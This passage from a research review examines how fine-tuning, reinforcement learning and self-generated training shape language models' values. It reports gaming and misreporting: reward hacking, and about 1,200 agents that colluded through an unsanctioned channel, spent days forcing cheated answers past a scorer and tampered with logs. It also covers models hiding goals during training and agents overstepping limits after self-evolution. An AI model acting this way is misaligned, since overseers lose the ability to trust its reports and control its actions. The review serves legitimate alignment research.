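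But selection can produce something that is new for practical purposes. A model that gets each step of a six-step task right 10 percent of the time completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises each step to 90 percent, the model succeeds 53 percent of the time, even though it could already do every step some of the time. Whether to call this a new ability is partly a question of definition. Selecting among a model's own attempts can also beat imitation. On the arithmetic puzzles, GRPO gained 60.4 points, while fine-tuning on a larger model's correct answers gained 25.5.

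The same question applies to values. In Pope's example of curt and kind answers, someone studying the finished model might think reward had created a value, but enough samples from the pretrained model would show that the value was already there.

### Which stage sets a model's expressed values

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the opinions that models expressed at many points after pretraining. The researchers asked each of four Llama and Qwen models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was supportive, opposed or neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92 percent.

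Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' opinions quickly, in a direction that depended on the examples. When a small Llama model trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations between users and an earlier chatbot, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, neutral answers barely increased, but supportive ones rose by 15 points. These shifts matched the data, since 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers had created both sets mainly to train models to follow instructions.

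Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models with preference optimisation, in which models learn from pairs of answers where one is marked as better. They compared three methods, PPO, DPO and SimPO. PPO is on-policy. It rewards the model's own answers using scores from a separate network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. DPO and SimPO are off-policy and train directly on the stored pairs. The researchers found that the models' opinions changed little with two widely used sets of pairs, but some of the shifts they report are fairly large. SimPO raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points and PPO by 20.

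They suspected that the better and worse answers in these pairs usually differed in style rather than in opinion. To test this, they created about 9,500 pairs in which the answers took opposite sides. When the supportive answer was marked as better, DPO raised the small Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points, SimPO raised it by 15, and PPO left it unchanged. When the opposing answer was marked as better, PPO lowered support by only 2 points.

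PPO, the on-policy method, had the smallest effect on opinions, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training a model on its own answers. PPO included a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts. PPO also can't reward an opinion unless the model expresses it, which a model with firmly supportive habits may seldom do. Imitating answers from people and other models, with no reward and no choice of data, moved opinions most in these experiments.

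Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports something similar in two much larger models. The researchers applied supervised fine-tuning to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, then compared the results with the released versions. The fine-tuned and released models behaved very similarly on moral dilemmas, harmful requests they should refuse, and a programming task in which they could cheat. This surprised the researchers, who warn that it may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

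This is evidence against the idea that a model needs rewarded experience of its own to acquire such dispositions. It is weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning could do, because if Google's rewards seldom favoured a change in these dispositions, the released models would look like the fine-tuned ones even if reinforcement learning is good at changing values.

Traits that a model picks up by imitation are also hard to remove. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* describes traits that fine-tuning gave Gemini, including displays of negative emotion and confusion about the date. Filtering out the training examples that showed unwanted traits often worked surprisingly poorly. Apparently, a model can pick up a disposition from examples that don't obviously display it.

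### Correct answers that taught a bad habit

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that developers didn't intend. For example, a model might notice that one of the tests for a program is wrong and write code that gives the wrong answer for just that case. The usual explanation is that earlier training rewarded similar tricks by mistake.

The forum post *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (Alex Turner), showed that this isn't the only possible cause. The researchers used context distillation, which trains a model on answers it wrote under particular instructions but leaves those instructions out of the training data. Their instructions encouraged hacking, but they trained the model only on the honest solutions. It still became more likely to hack, even on problems of the same kind as those in training.

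The reasoning before each solution seems to be part of the cause. According to comments on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, half of the reasoning texts mentioned a test case, 32 percent stated an intention to pass the tests and 20 percent identified the faulty test. A model that learns to reproduce this reasoning may become more likely to think about tests, and may sometimes act on those thoughts. Most of the texts looked innocent, though, so this explanation may be incomplete.

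This fits an important claim in shard theory. If training strengthens the computations that lead to an outcome, an honest result can strengthen a habit of thinking about how to pass, and a grader who looks only at outcomes won't notice. But the experiment used fine-tuning on stored answers, so the effect didn't require on-policy training, and it didn't require a mistaken reward either. The instructions determined what kind of reasoning the model produced, and the filter kept that reasoning along with the solution.

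### Two predictions about motives

The earliest direct search for shards in a trained network gave shard theory some support. In 2023, Turner and others studied a network trained by reinforcement learning to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout of the maze. Two influences seemed to shape its behaviour, each stronger in some contexts than in others.

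The network learned to head for the cheese and for the corner from its own rewarded actions. But it learned both because of the mazes its developers chose. In those mazes, going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same reward, so training gave the network no reason to prefer one. The network was also small and had no language, and heading for a corner is very different from holding a value.

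*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, works backward from the outcome of selection to the motivations that could have survived it. Its principle is that AI systems should end up with patterns of thought that lead to behaviour that causes those patterns to be selected. In the mazes, wanting cheese, wanting to reach the corner and wanting reward itself all meet this condition.

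The model also applies to selection outside reinforcement learning, such as when developers keep some of a system's answers as training examples and discard others. The model allows for at least three kinds of motive. A system might care about scoring well or being selected. It might have an unrelated long-term goal and behave well in training to keep its chance of pursuing that goal. Or it might have a collection of habits that each apply in particular contexts, which is roughly what shard theory predicts.

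The selection model includes a patchwork of such habits among its possible outcomes, so finding them wouldn't refute it. It differs from shard theory more on what determines which outcome training produces. Two coding assistants might reach the same final scores even though, in early practice, one got most of its rewards for finding bugs and the other for making tests pass. According to shard theory, those early rewards could produce lasting differences, because each assistant built later habits on earlier ones. Under the selection model, the early difference should matter less if later training selects hard enough for the same behaviour.

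Shard theory and the selection model also suggest different responses to a new opportunity. Suppose both assistants gain the ability to edit the tests. A shard theorist would look at which acts reward had strengthened in similar situations. If neither assistant had ever gained anything from tampering with a grader, the theorist would expect both mostly to go on fixing code. But an assistant that cared about its score might edit the tests at the first chance. Under the selection model, that motive is a serious possibility even if no such trick was ever rewarded. Nobody has yet run this comparison in a way that would settle the matter.

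*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that different motives can produce very similar behaviour in training and very different behaviour later. It also acknowledges that the behavioral selection model leaves out the effects of reflection. Shard theory gives reflection a larger role, as in Udell's law school example. A language model that knows it is in training could likewise influence what training strengthens by choosing how to behave. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* objects that the behavioral selection model separates training from later use, so it isn't clear how to apply it to a system that keeps learning after release.

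### Agents that worked on their scorer

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents behaved as if their score mattered to them more than the task. They were taking ExploitGym, a test that requires an agent to break into a program by exploiting a particular weakness and retrieve a secret piece of text. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what the testing organisation METR and Redwood Research found. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately communicated through an unsanctioned channel. Within four hours, they had found a way to cheat on any of the test's tasks. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the cheated answers, and tried to tamper with logs.

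An agent that wanted only the secret text could have stopped after four hours. An agent with the first kind of motive in the selection model, a concern with scoring well, would probably have kept working, as these agents did. But their continued effort is also compatible with a habit of finishing assigned tasks, if they believed a task wasn't finished until the scorer accepted the answer.

The test itself may have encouraged this. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* point out that the instructions said agents would fail if they used any weakness other than the intended one. The report estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the programs were impossible to break into that way. An agent given an impossible task and warned about how it would be graded has a reason to think about the grader, whatever its earlier training rewarded. The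 agents also influenced one another through the shared channel, so the 1,200 agents are not independent observations. At least one declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

The investigators couldn't have identified the cause of the behaviour. They examined one week of activity and couldn't question the main model involved, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. According to one of the readers, the investigation's terms also excluded how and why the behaviour arose. Even full access to that model wouldn't show whether reinforcement learning had made it care about scores, whether it had picked up the idea from text about hackers and tests, or whether the instructions alone were enough to cause the behaviour.

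Answering that would take comparisons between models whose training differs in one respect. *Steering RL Training* does this on a smaller scale, comparing models trained on tasks with a loophole that allows reward hacking to a model trained on tasks without the loophole. The comparison model and the loophole model trained without countermeasures both learn from their own rewarded answers, so any difference in their later hacking must come from the tasks or from chance. Testing the effect of self-produced data as well would require a third model, trained on the loophole model's hacks and rewards without ever acting for itself, like the passive twin in the Atari experiments.

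## Models that generate their own data and set their own tasks

Developers chose the tasks in all of those experiments, but a model can also produce some or all of its own training material. In some methods it controls only the moves in a game, while in others it also writes the problems it trains on. If pretraining falls short mainly because the learner can't choose its experience, these methods should come closest to correcting the problem.

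### Playing against oneself

In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero later did the same with Go, chess and shogi. In self-play, people set the rules and decide what counts as winning. The program makes the moves for both sides, so it determines which positions it learns from. Its opponent improves as fast as it does, which keeps the games challenging.

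A habit can reinforce itself in this setting. A program that tends to attack early gets plenty of practice attacking and defending against attacks, but little practice at slow games. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) mentions methods that help prevent this narrowing, including training against a varied population of opponents.

### Training on one's own successes

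In bootstrapped reasoning, people set the problems and the model writes the solutions it later trains on. Zhao, Wu and colleagues write in *Absolute Zero* (2025) that STaR (2022) was one of the first methods to do this with language models. The model writes out its reasoning for each problem, developers keep the solutions that reach the right answer, and the model trains on those before trying again. Zhao and colleagues describe OpenAI's o1 as one of the first models to apply the idea on a large scale.

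The model's abilities affect which problems end up in its training data, even though it doesn't choose which ones it attempts. If it solves 80 of 100 algebra problems and 10 of 100 geometry problems, algebra makes up 89 percent of its new training examples. As in shard theory, success at something brings more practice at it, whereas the difficulty filters used with GRPO have the opposite effect. STaR partly offsets the imbalance by giving the model the right answers to problems it failed and asking for reasoning that leads to them.

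The order of the problems can matter here too. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model that trained first on logic puzzles about two or three people and then on puzzles about four or five reached an average accuracy of 44.8 percent. It reached 41.2 percent with easy and hard puzzles mixed from the start, and 31.0 percent without training. The easy-to-hard order also helped when the researchers supplied the correct answers, so the advantage wasn't specific to self-training.

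### A model that writes its own problems

Zhao and colleagues had a model write the problems as well. Each problem in their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, involves a short computer program, an input and an output, because a computer can check the answers. For example, a program might add up the even numbers in a list, so the input 3, 4, 10 gives the output 14. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that would give 14, or write the program from a description and some examples.

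A round of training goes roughly like this:

1. The model sees a few tasks it wrote earlier and has to write a different one.
2. The programming language Python runs the new program. The task is valid if the program runs without errors, avoids certain risky packages and gives the same output twice. Valid tasks join a store that supplies examples for later rounds.
3. The model attempts the task several times, and Python checks each answer. A correct answer earns a reward of 1.
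4. The model also earns a reward for having proposed the task, which depends on how often it succeeded.
5. Both rewards change the same set of weights, so the model learns to propose tasks and to solve them.

The researchers started the process with a single example, a program that returns whatever it receives. The reward for proposing a task is:

reward = 1 − solve rate, or 0 if the solve rate is 0 or 1

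| Solve rate | Reward for proposing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The model has no success to learn from |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | The task is hard, but the model sometimes succeeds |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | The model has less left to learn |
| 1 | 0 | The model has nothing left to learn |

The reward is highest for tasks the model solves in only one of its attempts. With eight attempts, such a task earns 0.875. This reward favours harder tasks than GRPO's advantage calculation does, since GRPO's advantages are largest in total when half the answers are correct.

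### How well it worked

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on standard coding and mathematics problems and averaged the scores. The table's last column gives the best result they list for the same starting model after reinforcement learning on problems people selected.

| Starting model | Before training | After self-set tasks | After human-selected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
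| The same size, specialised in code | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

The code model's score of 50.4 beat the best earlier result by 1.8 points, which is the paper's main claim, but the earlier result came from the ordinary Qwen model, trained on 57,000 mathematics problems. With the same starting model, human-selected tasks led to better results than self-generated ones in two of the three cases. It is still remarkable that a model came so close without any problems from outside.

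Larger models gained more. The code models gained 5.7 points with 3 billion weights, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. On tests similar to the models' own tasks, the smallest seemed to level off after about 200 updates, while the two larger ones kept improving.

Rewarding the model for its choice of tasks contributed little. When the researchers rewarded the ordinary Qwen model only for solving tasks, its average fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Leaving out the examples of earlier tasks lowered the average more, to 43.8. So most of the benefit probably came from practising on varied tasks with reliable answers.

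Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, applied a similar idea to ordinary mathematics questions, which Python can't check in the same way. They used two copies of one model. The Challenger writes questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer counts as correct, and the Challenger's reward depends on how many answers match it:

reward = 1 − 2 × |share of matching answers − ½|

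The Challenger receives a reward of 1 when five of the Solver's ten answers to a question match, 0.6 when three or seven match, and nothing when all ten match. It also loses reward if it writes many similar questions. The Solver then trains on the questions for which three to seven of its answers matched.

R-Zero raised the average mathematics score of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights from 42.6 to 49.9. In the same tests, Absolute Zero training gave 46.4, and training on questions from an untrained Challenger gave 45.0. Training on human-labelled problems gave about 50.6, only slightly more than R-Zero.

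### Where the gains stop

R-Zero's improvements didn't last. The model with 4 billion weights got better for three rounds and then sharply worse, and one with 0.6 billion weights started to decline after the first round. As the questions became harder, the Solver's most common answer, which served as the label, was wrong more often. The share of correct labels fell from 79 to 63 percent over three rounds in one check, and from 71 to 49 percent in another with a different grader.

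Wrong labels can't fully explain the decline. The smallest model began to get worse when 71 percent of its labels were right, whereas the larger one was still improving at 49 percent. Using a single model for both roles produced more wrong labels, and performance peaked after one round, perhaps because the model was overconfident about questions it had written itself.

Systems from 2026 have tried to give the loop better feedback. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes agents that write their own questions and use an external search system to answer them, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the Challenger and Solver. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) adds a step that diagnoses what the model needs to practise, but keeps R-Zero's rule that the best question is one on which half the answers agree.

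Researchers explain the plateaus in different ways. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites one study that attributes them to question-writing models learning to exploit their reward, and another that found that controlling which questions enter training matters more than refining the reward. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), describes collapse as the default when developers fail to control the data or to tie the reward to something real. In the *Vocabulary Dropout* experiments, the variety of new questions stopped growing early, at about when the Solver stopped improving in earlier work. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) points out that questions can seem to get harder while repeating the same structure.

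### Losing rare cases

A more general problem, model collapse, can occur when models train on text that earlier models wrote. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues brought it to wide attention in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) traces it mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data.

Suppose one document in 1,000 defends an unusual moral view. A model learns this proportion exactly and writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. There is a 37 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them defends the view, leaving the successor no examples of it. If every later model also trains only on 1,000 documents from the one before, the view has about an 84 percent chance of disappearing within ten generations. Real datasets are far larger, which would protect this view, but much rarer views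 could still disappear.

The main remedy for model collapse is to keep the old data when adding new data, much as the urn model keeps the old balls when new ones arrive. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models didn't collapse if developers kept the real data and added model-written data to it. But *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that the final model can still be worse than one trained only on real data. Developers can also add new real data in each round.

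Using Python to reject wrong answers adds information that didn't come from the model, but it can't bring back a kind of problem that the model has stopped writing. Huang and colleagues suspect that a loss of variety contributed to R-Zero's decline.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Model-written data can also carry traits that a reader wouldn't notice. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a teacher model with some trait writes data unrelated to it, and a student model trained on the data picks up the trait.

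In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría tested how general this is by repeating the experiment with models anyone can download. They told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal, had it continue number sequences, and removed any output that wasn't correctly formatted numbers. They then trained a student model on 10,000 of the remaining outputs and asked for its favourite animal.

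In many cases, students named the teacher's favourite more often than a control student did, and the effect was stronger for politicians than for animals. When the teacher's favourite was Donald Trump, a Qwen student named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with about 0.06 percent for the control. A simple classifier did barely better than chance at telling number sequences written by a panda-loving teacher from ordinary ones.

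But the effect was uneven. Qwen students became less likely to name dogs, elephants or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals, and a Ministral model showed almost no effect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits pass most consistently between models derived from the same original, a condition that is always met when a model trains on its own output.

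Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, think the effect depends on fine-tuning with LoRA, which reduces the computing resources needed by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. In their experiments, traits transferred best with additions of intermediate size, and not at all when the researchers trained every weight. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers with the system prompt from its training and 12.9 percent with an empty one, compared with 8.9 percent for the untrained model.

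A model may still have a trait that doesn't show in its answers. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, passed a preference for owls through ten generations of Qwen models, each trained only on numbers from the one before. The original teachers mentioned owls every time they had to choose an animal. The rate fell to 55.6 percent in the first generation and 21.1 percent in the tenth. With an empty system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity was still shifted in the direction of the teachers'. The researchers had picked two of the three teachers because they produced plenty of usable numbers, so the trait might fade faster in other chains.

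These students all learned by copying a teacher's output. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that traits can also pass to a model that trains on its own output with GRPO. The student writes lists with no visible connection to the trait, and a judge model that has the trait scores each list by how likely the judge itself would have been to write it. The student acquires the trait, although it never trains on the judge's text and nobody rewards the trait itself. The baby's reward strengthened the actions that led to the juice, but this result suggests that reward can also create a preference with no obvious connection to the rewarded act.

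### Improving the data or the algorithm

In a post, Pope, Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler tentatively argue that AI systems which improve their own training data pose a greater risk than those which improve their training algorithms. They think a model's behaviour comes mostly from its data, and that most improvements to algorithms so far have been "value neutral". A new network design might learn faster, for example, without making the model more hostile. They see the same pattern in people, whose values now change mainly through culture rather than through evolution of the brain's learning rules. They also expected the risk from data to arrive sooner, because models at the time were already good at simple data curation but far from human level at AI research.

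In one of their examples, a model with a slight bias against some group cleans up its own training data by removing texts it finds implausible. It removes too many favourable texts about the group, so the next model is more biased and removes even more. Suppose half the texts are favourable at first, and each round removes 10 percent of the favourable ones and no others. After ten rounds, only 26 percent of the remaining texts would be favourable, even if the bias never grew.

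Fine-tuning experiments by Bhatia and colleagues partly support them, since example answers quickly changed the models' opinions. But learning rules aren't always neutral. GRPO, for example, tends to favour the more common correct solution.

### How close this comes to a child's choices

Absolute Zero gives a model some choice of task, which models lack in pretraining and in most reinforcement learning. It also provides a little continuity, because the tasks the model writes are stored and influence the ones it writes later.

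But developers set the reward for choosing a task, and it depends only on the task's difficulty. A task about sorting names earns the same reward as one about the area of a triangle if the model solves both equally often. The model gets no reward for proposing a kind of task it has already mastered. A child can ask for her favourite video for the hundredth time because she enjoys it, but this reward would discourage a model from making the equivalent choice. Among human motives, the reward is closest to curiosity, since infants also attend most to things that are neither too simple nor too complex. It leaves out most other reasons people have for choosing an experience, such as wanting to see a friend.

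People also choose experiences according to the values they already have. Udell's law student turned down a place to avoid becoming more egoistic. If a model avoided certain tasks for a similar reason, it would lose reward whenever those tasks were the right difficulty.

A model's existing habits influence which tasks it chooses in a way that developers didn't intend. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) reports that models tend to propose tidy, familiar tasks like those in their pretraining data and to neglect rarer material, such as subtle metaphors, so they get more practice at what was already familiar. Developers treat this as a fault to correct. R-Zero, for example, penalizes similar questions, and when Huang and colleagues removed the penalty, its average mathematics score fell from 49.1 to 45.8.

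### Dispositions after self-set training

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how this kind of training affects safety. They gave harmful requests to Qwen models before and after Absolute Zero training, and every model responded safely less often afterwards. When they ran the training themselves for 200 updates and tested the models every ten updates, safety declined gradually. They also tested SEAgent, a computer-using agent that builds its own curriculum from its recent failures. Before this training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterwards it carried out such instructions and clicked on the websites.

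Shao and colleagues compared each model with its earlier self, so their results don't show whether choosing the tasks caused the decline. A model that practises only programming might lose its caution whoever writes the problems. But GRPO with developer-set tasks caused little forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments, which included two safety tests. The two studies used models and tests that were too different to settle the question. Shao and colleagues measured safety rather than preferences, so their results also can't show whether a model comes to favour the kinds of task it has often set itself.

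Zhao and colleagues describe an "uh-oh moment" when their Llama model wrote during one task that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The model occasionally wrote other worrying passages, but it could have picked up such language in pretraining.

An agent's own experience can also change its behaviour without changing its weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent summarise strategies from its earlier work and then gave it those summaries to read. Its refusal rate for harmful programming requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent. In another test, they gave agents records of past actions and the feedback that followed. One customer service agent, whose records linked refunds with good feedback, began offering refunds that nobody had asked for.
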